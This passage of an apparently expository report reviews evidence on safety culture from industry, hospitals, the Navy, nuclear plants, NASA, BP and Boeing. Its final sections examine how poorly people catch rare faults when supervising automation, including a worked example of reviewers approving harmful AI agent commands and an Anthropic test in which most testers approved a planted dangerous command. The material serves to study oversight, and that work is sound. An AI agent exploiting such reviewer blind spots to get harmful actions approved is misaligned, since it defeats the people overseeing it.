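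If 1% of plants have a major accident in a given year, and all of those accidents happen in the half of plants with the worse climate scores, the correlation between being in that half and having an accident is about 0.10 (√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of plants that have an accident). If the worse half instead has twice the risk of the better half, which would matter a great deal in practice, the correlation falls to about 0.03. A researcher would have to follow about 7,000 plants for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. By comparison, the pooled evidence on group climate and later injuries covers 448 groups.

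The evidence on more serious injuries is already thin. When Beus and his co-authors counted only injuries that US rules require employers to record, which excludes those needing no more than first aid, group climate had an average correlation of −0.08 with later injuries. That average comes from two samples totalling 50 groups. Studies that included minor injuries averaged −0.24, but the margins of error overlap. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) came closer to the causes of major accidents by studying process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. But they related climate to incidents over one year, too short a time to expect many disasters.

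UK injury figures suggest that reducing minor injuries does not guarantee a reduction in serious ones. *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, a 2019 opinion piece by the safety consultant Cooper, compared injury counts from 1986 to 2018. Injuries that kept people off work for a few days fell by about 66%, while deaths and serious injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. Cooper took this as a sign that three decades of safety initiatives had mostly reduced lesser injuries. The counts are a rough guide, because the reporting rules changed twice and companies misclassified some serious injuries as minor. They also contain no safety climate scores, so they cannot show what would have happened without efforts to improve culture.

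Safety climate is modestly linked to everyday injuries, but nobody has shown that it predicts rare major accidents. A company whose engineers score well on a safety climate survey still needs other evidence that a serious agent incident is unlikely.

### What surveys of software teams add

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially bad news. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information for personal power and punish anyone who brings bad news. In a bureaucratic organisation, departments protect their territory and tend to ignore the messenger. In a generative organisation, people look for problems, share responsibility for them and respond to a failure by finding out what happened. Westrum described these types in a 2004 article on patient safety, and they have since become popular in software.

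DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys software professionals about how they work. Its questionnaires ask how far people agree with statements about their team, such as that colleagues actively seek information and that failure leads to an inquiry. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who led the early surveys, reported on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams with a more generative culture tended to deliver software better, as measured by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how often changes failed and how quickly they restored service.

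DORA's researchers reported in 2022 that organisations with high trust and little blame were 1.6 times as likely as others to make above-average use of the security practices in their survey. In 2023 they reported that teams with a generative culture had 30% higher organisational performance.

These surveys cover the kind of team that now runs AI agents, but they have the same weaknesses as the climate studies. The same person usually describes both the team's culture and its performance. Respondents volunteer, so people from struggling or secretive companies may be missing. The surveys compare teams at a single point in time, so a link between trust and performance might exist because success makes a team more trusting. They also measure failed releases and slow recovery, which matter to a business but are not the same as harm. An agent that deletes the wrong records may cause more damage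 than many failed releases that engineers quickly reverse.

### Giving feedback to supervisors

Trials can settle some questions that surveys leave open, but there are few good trials on safety culture. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, found no eligible study that tested safety culture as a means of reducing accidents. It found 11 that tried to change safety climate or norms, two of them randomised. It also found moderate evidence that coaching or feedback aimed at individual workers had no effect. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) describes the existing reviews of safety measures as limited and uneven in quality.

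Supervisors are a more promising target. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) pooled 136 studies of what shapes safety climate and found that interactions between people had the strongest link to it. Zohar (2002) had already tested this in a workshop that maintained heavy equipment. Researchers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor to work out how often the supervisor talked about safety and how often about speed or schedules. Each supervisor received a weekly score. Their managers also saw the scores and made clear that they expected safety to come first.

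Supervisors who got this feedback began to talk about safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not change. In the groups with feedback, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores rose. These gains held during the follow-up period, which lasted months. However, managers had learned to carry on the interviews themselves, so the trial did not test whether the gains would last if the interviews stopped.

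Zohar's group later ran a randomised trial with a lighter programme. Each supervisor in the experimental group had two feedback sessions, six weeks apart, on how well they combined safety and production in everyday conversation, based on reports from seven to nine of their own workers. Eight weeks after the 12-week programme, safety climate, teamwork, workers' reports of their workload and the scores given by separate safety auditors had all improved. The control group did not change on these measures, but its members reported safer behaviour, so the audit scores are better evidence than the workers' own accounts. Eight weeks is too short to show whether supervisors kept the new habit.

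A company could copy this method with little effort for the people who oversee agents. Each week, someone would ask a few engineers whether their manager's last conversation about a release focused on checking it or finishing it. The answers would describe what managers do under pressure, which a yearly climate survey tends to miss.

### One infection routine in Michigan and England

Hospitals have run larger tests of safety routines, with outcomes that are easier to count. Doctors in intensive care often give drugs through a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive care units to follow five steps when using these catheters: wash their hands, use sterile clothing and drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed.

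None of these steps was new, so the programme focused on getting people to follow them every time. Units put the supplies on one cart, used a checklist and chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. Staff stopped a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Teams saw their own infection rates monthly and quarterly. The units also ran a broader programme to improve their safety culture.

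The results, published in 2006, covered 103 units. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. In a follow-up that included 90 of the units, the average was 1.1 after about three years, one of the longest records of a safety routine lasting beyond its launch. The study had no control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Other researchers later found that deaths among older intensive care patients fell more in Michigan than in neighbouring states, which makes a real benefit more likely.

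England repeated the programme from 2009 under the name Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues followed 215 intensive care units, which joined in four groups at different times. In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups at the end, a drop of 60%. Because the units joined in stages, the researchers could see that rates were already falling and did not fall faster once a unit's staff had been trained, which a simple before-and-after study would have missed. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care fell at a similar pace. The programme may have helped, but the researchers could separate little of its effect from this wider improvement.

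England had less to gain, because its starting infection rate was about half of Michigan's average. Its hospitals had already been through several national infection campaigns, and many units were using parts of the routine before the programme began. The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed units and interviewed staff, also found that English staff were more likely than Michigan staff to see the programme as another government scheme imposed from above. Some believed they had already solved the problem, and some distrusted the infection figures because units collected them in different ways. In Michigan, a hospital association and respected clinicians had built a network in which units could see that others were improving, and staff came to regard infections as failures they were responsible for preventing.

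This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and nobody randomly assigned hospitals to a supportive network or a government campaign. The lower starting rate and the earlier campaigns, rather than culture, might explain much of the difference.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check for allergies and expected blood loss, and count the instruments. Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 operations before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards.

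The team reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. These are large effects for a few minutes of conversation, and the study had no control group. Deaths fell most clearly in the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. The fall from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four hospitals in richer countries could have been chance. Even with researchers present, staff completed six basic safety steps in only 57% of operations, up from 34%.

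The team also surveyed staff about safety and teamwork. The average score rose only from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, but hospitals with larger rises tended to have larger falls in complications. With only eight hospitals, this weakly suggests that attitudes and results improve together, and it does not show which came first.

From 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist. David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals, comparing more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

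The Ontario result is consistent with the checklist having a worthwhile benefit, but not with a halving of deaths like the one in the first study. Its confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk, and three months gave teams little time to learn a new way of working together.

How people used the checklist probably mattered as well. At the eight hospitals, local leaders introduced it while a research team watched. Ontario required hospitals to report that they used it, but not to train their teams. Records of completed checks can also be unreliable. At a children's hospital in Texas, researchers watched 142 operations for which the records showed that staff had completed every check due before the first cut. On average, the teams had carried out about four of the 13 checks. In the terms of the first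 section, the hospital had poor operational discipline even though its formal safety management looked perfect.

Results from South Carolina suggest that preparation can make a difference. Hospitals there could join a programme that helped them adapt the checklist, train their teams and observe how people used it. In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the state's other hospitals they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. But those 14 hospitals chose to join and finished the programme, so they may already have been better at improving care.

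## Field studies and accident inquiries in hazardous industries

Few surveys or trials follow an organisation for more than three years, which is too short to show whether a routine outlasts the people who introduced it. Field studies and accident inquiries cover longer periods in more detail. The US Navy and the American nuclear industry have maintained some demanding routines for decades. NASA, BP and Boeing let important ones lapse, although people inside all three had noticed trouble beforehand.

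### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The Berkeley researchers sailed on two US Navy aircraft carriers while the crews trained off California and crossed the Pacific. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work that looked hard to do safely. Aircraft landed on a short, moving deck close to fuel and live weapons. Many of the crew were about 20 years old, and almost all of them left within 40 months.

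An aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and the crew must set the engines that brake the cable to suit that aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook off the aircraft, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll over the end of the deck. Separate teams set the four engines by hand while people in two other places repeated the settings, and up to a dozen people listened in. Experienced listeners reacted at once to anything unexpected, even though they did not follow every word.

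By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise. These required about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong one. Senior crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years. From this, Rochlin and his co-authors estimated an error rate of about one in a million. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the extra listeners were needed.

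The Navy also gave junior sailors the authority and the duty to halt flights when they saw a danger. A sailor who was wrong might hear criticism but faced no penalty, and one who was right often received public praise.

The researchers were surprised to conclude that the constant turnover helped. Nearly everyone was teaching a newcomer or learning the next job, new officers questioned old procedures, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. But the benefit depended on having time to practise. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the crew had to finish it during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk. The evaluators adjusted their procedures to compensate, and the crew passed. Rochlin and colleagues warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation whose officers hesitated to say that a ship was not ready.

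Air traffic controllers work very differently from the carrier crews. They keep aircraft a generous fixed distance apart, such as five miles, they tend to stay in the job for years, and their equipment seldom changes. But as on the carriers, colleagues check their work as it happens. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), described how other controllers gathered around a busy colleague to help watch the traffic. The controllers' managers were also more willing to reduce the work. After the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, the aviation regulator, the FAA, cut flights to the number the remaining staff could handle.

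The Berkeley group watched only some of the teams in each organisation, and according to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, those teams were not necessarily representative of the whole. An aircraft carrier's crew also navigates, stores weapons and feeds 6,000 people, and the findings about the flight deck may not hold for those tasks.

### SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher

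On 10 April 1963, the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship. They found 14% of those joints substandard, which suggests that the submarine went back to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

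The Navy believes that a joint burst, seawater short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface. The Day's *Experts* describes how two analysts, Bruce Rule and Norman Polmar, concluded instead from underwater sound recordings that an electrical failure came first.

Within two months, the Navy had set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a submarine recover from flooding, and it leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. The Navy will not certify a submarine without signed records of the materials, the work and the tests, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". It calls these records objective quality evidence.

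Certification continues after the submarine enters service. Whenever workers open a protected system, the people who authorise, perform and check the work must all sign for it. Three separate offices share control. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but only the engineering office can approve a departure from a technical requirement, and a safety office audits everyone. Any of the three can stop a certification until an issue is settled. According to a U.S. Navy presentation, auditors examine each authorised shipyard and supplier every two years, and each must audit itself first. Every year, staff watch a film about the Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

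The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, wrote that the Navy had not lost a certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

This record is impressive, but the comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect because losses had already become rarer. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 or so years between the end of the Second World War and 1963. At that rate it would have lost six or seven more by 2003. Two of the three were the Cochino, which caught fire in 1949, and the Stickleback, which sank after a collision in 1958, and SUBSAFE is not mainly meant to prevent fires or collisions. The Navy also replaced its diesel submarines with nuclear ones over the same decades.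 SUBSAFE probably deserves some credit for the lower losses, but nobody can say how much.

The programme's history may be more informative, because it includes a decline that the Navy caught. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, the Navy reviewed the programme and created an independent audit office. Its auditors found discrepancies, and several protected components failed. A group of senior reviewers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. According to Sullivan, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. The Navy responded by insisting again on strict compliance and protecting the safety office from outside pressure.

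Audits of signed records can miss forgeries. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) describes how, over 32 years, a metallurgist at a Navy supplier falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for 30 submarines. SUBSAFE still appears to work, however. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had effectively implemented the programme's quality rules in maintaining its Virginia-class submarines, and made no recommendations (DoW IG, 2026).

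### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The Navy owns all its submarines and can order its shipyards to comply, but American nuclear plants belonged to dozens of separate companies when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. The companies realised that another accident at any plant could close all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, in addition to the government's inspections. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, tells INPO's early history.

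INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch people work as well as read the paperwork, and can recognise poor practice because they do the same job. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but its president discusses them at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business it endangers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades.

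Pressure from peers was not always enough. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its managers did little. In March 1987, the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO's criticism carried far more weight after that. Its president wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left in early 1988.

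In 2010 James Ellis, who then headed INPO, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical nuclear plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. Regulators had also become stricter over this period, and owners earn more when reactors run without interruption, so INPO's contribution is hard to isolate.

INPO's inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. For more than two years, rust and acid deposits had clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors, and staff had changed them more and more often, eventually every other day. Neither INPO nor the regulator recognised the clogged filters as a sign of the leak and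 the corrosion.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 gave NASA much stronger reasons to be careful than most organisations ever have. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold stiffened the rubber seals in the rockets' joints. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A seal failed and seven astronauts died. A presidential commission then called for a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the shuttle's safety staff still depended on the programme for much of their funding.

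Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had hit it on most flights, and engineers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. Vaughan had described the same pattern in the Challenger case and called it the normalisation of deviance.

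A more specific warning had come three months earlier, when foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. NASA's managers asked for a study but did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with it formally before the next launch. The study's deadline then slipped until after Columbia's launch.

The required daily management meetings also lapsed during the flight. Managers met only five times in 16 days and skipped a holiday weekend just after the foam strike. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers saw no need for them without evidence of danger, which the engineers could hardly provide without the pictures. The engineers' computer model had been tested only against debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. As with Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA's rules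 required proof that it was safe. Columbia broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) held the shuttle programme's management practices as responsible for the accident as the foam. It traced these practices to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure. The shuttle workforce had shrunk by about 40% since 1993, and managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for launching a section of the space station. Some of them had a screensaver that counted down to it. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reproduces a passage in which the board also blamed the habit of regarding the shuttle as operational when it was still experimental. This habit gives people less reason to investigate unexpected events.

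NASA had plenty of advice. Its staff had been studying SUBSAFE since August 2002, and NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), dated four weeks before Columbia's launch, includes plans for them to observe a SUBSAFE audit. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme had been using the Challenger accident to train its own people since 1996, and more than 5,000 had taken the course by 2003. In May 2003, three months after losing Columbia, 45 senior NASA managers attended a Navy seminar on the Challenger launch decision.

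### BP's refineries before Texas City

Unlike NASA's managers, who saw the warning signs but judged them acceptable, BP's senior managers were looking at figures that could not have shown them the danger. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. Those who died were in or near temporary trailers that managers had allowed close to the unit, and some had just come back from a lunch celebrating a month without an injury that kept anyone off work.

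Operators had exceeded the tower's proper liquid level during most of the earlier start-ups that investigators reviewed. On the day of the explosion, a level alarm failed. The same stack had released flammable material eight times since 1994, but the refinery's managers had properly investigated few of these near-misses. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed and interviewed staff told the managers that many workers came to work afraid they might die there.

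BP set up and paid for an independent panel at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board. The Baker panel, as it is usually called after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, included Nancy Leveson and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the Navy's reactor programme. The panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries before the explosion (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel said that BP's managers had "mistakenly interpreted" the injury figures as evidence about process safety.

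A manager can reduce injuries from falls by repairing steps and issuing better boots without checking any pressure vessels. If executives see only the injury rate, a budget cut that postpones equipment tests may appear to do no harm.

The problems extended well beyond Texas City. Consultants for the panel found overdue equipment tests, neglected thinning pipes and near-misses from which managers had learned nothing. The trade magazine ISHN reported that this failure to learn occurred at all five of BP's US refineries. In a statement quoted by CSNews, the panel said each refinery had a "lack of operating disciplines" and tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

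The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve incident reporting and adopt new ways of measuring safety. BP executives still valued low injury figures. On 20 April 2010, they visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The rig exploded that night, killing 11 people.

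### Boeing's reforms on paper and on the factory floor

Boeing's case is unusual because a panel examined its safety culture after the company had made extensive reforms. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing then created a board committee on safety, a chief safety officer, a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up and a formal safety management system, which the FAA accepted in 2020. Congress ordered an outside review, and 24 experts from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers began work in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys and held more than 250 interviews.

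On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and had closed it without replacing four bolts. Boeing required a written record whenever workers removed such a part, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody had created one. The company had known for years that staff did not follow this procedure consistently, but its corrections had not worked. SUBSAFE's rule that workers sign for every protected system they open is meant to prevent this kind of omission.

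The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The findings suggest why warnings at Boeing often had little effect, although the experts did not investigate the accident. Employees did not know which of several reporting systems to use. Many doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but nobody consistently entered those conversations into the safety system. A manager could end up investigating a complaint about their own department while deciding the complainant's pay. Employees who reported a concern often never learned what happened to it.

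More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspected work and approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised them to protect their independence, but some still reported to their old supervisors, and the panel found that retaliation was still possible through salaries and the order of lay-offs. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms worked, Boeing had none. The company counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not test what they had learned. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022.

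Boeing told the FAA in 2009 that it expected a formal safety management system to bring only small benefits, and in 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a legal settlement. According to the experts, when Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its specialists in human performance worked closely with pilots and engineers in Seattle and set the standard for the industry. Reorganisations, job cuts and the relocation of the company's headquarters gradually weakened that group. These were business decisions, and Boeing's safety system had no detailed procedure for identifying which business decisions affected safety.

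The panel's evidence is mostly interviews and documents, so it cannot show how common each problem was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Even so, staff in many roles expressed similar doubts about whether the safety programme would last.

The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it accepted all 53 recommendations. A month later, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA's oversight processes for Boeing production issues were not effective.

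From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Inspectors found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates again (FAA, 2026). This was a sensible test of whether Boeing's certifiers were more lenient than the regulator's. But Boeing's certifiers knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the results are little evidence of whether a mechanic in the factory now feels free to report a mistake.

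Boeing is still under pressure to produce. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company is trying to raise 737 MAX output from 42 to 47 aircraft a month while preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs, and that the inspector general is again auditing the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. In *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (Reuters, 2026), the company's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, warned against relying only on dashboards and reports, because difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor. He added that employees will keep speaking up if they feel heard, respected and protected. The panel had found in 2024 that many employees did not trust the company to treat them this way.

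### How far these cases can be trusted

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when, because investigators can compel testimony and read old emails. They can show that a deadline slipped or that a manager turned down a request. A questionnaire could not have revealed that NASA's engineers needed the pictures they were requesting in order to justify the request. This kind of detail is more useful than a correlation to anyone designing a safety routine.

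It is much harder to learn from inquiries how dangerous a lapse was. All five of BP's US refineries had poor operating discipline, but only one exploded. Foam struck shuttles on most flights before a strike destroyed one of them. Perrow's point about hindsight also applies to warnings. If a company receives 200 serious-sounding warnings for every major accident, an inquiry may find that someone predicted the accident, even though 199 similar predictions were wrong. None of these inquiries counted the false alarms. The Navy made sure that sailors on its carriers faced little penalty for raising a false alarm, which is a reasonable policy even when nobody knows what share of warnings are false.

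The findings of these cases are also similar partly because the same people and ideas shaped them. Vaughan worked with the Columbia board, and Leveson sat on the Baker panel. The experts who reviewed Boeing assessed it against Reason's components of a safety culture, so they naturally described its failings in his terms. Matching conclusions from separate industries are therefore not fully independent evidence.

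The successful cases have the opposite problem, because researchers chose them for their good records. The most convincing episodes are those in which people recognised a decline before they knew how it would end, as the Navy's reviewers did in the 1980s. Better comparisons would need similar information about good and bad organisations doing the same work. INPO has collected such information on every American nuclear plant for more than four decades but keeps most of it confidential. In 2014, however, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes published an analysis of one INPO survey of 63 plant sites. Sites with better safety culture scores tended to do better on several other measures of safety, though the links varied in strength and most of the measures came from around the same time as the survey.

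## How well people supervise automation: experiments and usage records

Accident inquiries seldom reveal how many faults people caught before the one they missed. Experimenters can count both caught and missed faults because they plant the faults themselves. Psychologists have done this since the early 1990s with volunteers who monitor an automated system that sometimes fails, and in 2026 Anthropic published a similar test of people who approve an AI agent's commands. Companies also have records of how people supervise agents in everyday work, but these rarely show what the supervisors missed.

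### Watching a system that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss faults. Forty volunteers used a simple flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored other equipment for malfunctions. The volunteers had to spot the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some volunteers and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

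Volunteers caught about 82% of the malfunctions that the routine missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the equipment caught nearly all the malfunctions, however reliable the routine was. Volunteers could evidently recognise a malfunction, so those with other work probably missed malfunctions because they looked too seldom. An engineer who approves an agent's commands between other tasks is in much the same position.

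In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments that had followed. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for attention, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other information. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

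The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as its reliability warrants will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, researchers have to show that people checked less than they should have. Manzey and others later did this by recording which information volunteers opened before accepting an automated diagnosis, and many opened less than they needed. Moray's point still matters to a company that checks only a sample of its agents' actions, because that policy will let some faults through even if nobody is careless.

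### When automation also chooses the action

Some automated systems only highlight information, while others choose an action and carry it out. Many psychologists expect that the more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

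The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. The correlations there were 0.68 and −0.90, though only some of the six tested a breakdown. AI agents go well beyond helping to choose the action, since they both choose actions and carry them out.

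Most of the volunteers were students, so the result might not hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and found that more automation did not make them worse at handling failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in this test was a valve that did not close, while the automated procedures worked as intended. They added that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes people worse at coping when the automation itself fails. They accepted that nobody yet knows whether the effect holds in complex real work.

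An agent may well help an engineer repair a broken server, but the same engineer may have trouble noticing when the agent issues a wrong command.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

Harmful requests from agents are probably rare, and people are bad at finding rare things even without automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated images of baggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

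Real targets are often rarer than that. Screening in North America finds about three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity does not explain all of these misses, because tumours can be faint and smugglers hide weapons.

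Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. One is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. In its experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

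These studies used pictures, whereas an approval request is a few lines of text. A command that deletes a database may be easy to recognise for anyone who reads it. But both explanations concern how long and how attentively people look, so they could also apply to reading.

### A thousand approval requests a day

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 approval requests a day, two of which are harmful. If reviewers detect 82% of harmful requests, the higher rate from 1993, they approve an average of 0.36 harmful requests a day, or about 130 a year. At the lower rate of 33%, they approve 1.34 a day, or about 490 a year. If they catch or miss each request independently, their chance of approving no harmful requests on a given day is 67% at the higher rate (0.82²) and 11% at the lower one (0.33²).

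Real reviewers might do worse than either group of volunteers. Only 0.2% of the requests in this example are harmful, whereas the 1993 volunteers encountered malfunctions every few minutes. Spending 30 seconds on each request would also take one person more than eight hours, a full working day.

The company would have trouble finding out how good its reviewers were. Perfect reviewers would approve 99.8% of the requests, and reviewers who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100%, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. To measure their performance, somebody has to know which requests were harmful.

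### Testers who approved an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Claude Code had usually asked users for approval before running a command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one of these prompts with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

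Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If reviewers at the company in the example above refused 13.6% of harmful requests, they would approve about 630 a year.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have done them little harm. People who click quickly get through more prompts in a session, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached the 50th prompt. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing a product it sells so that software, rather than the user, approves most commands. Still, even the early rate of 17% is about half the lower rate from 1993, and these commands were meant to be obvious.

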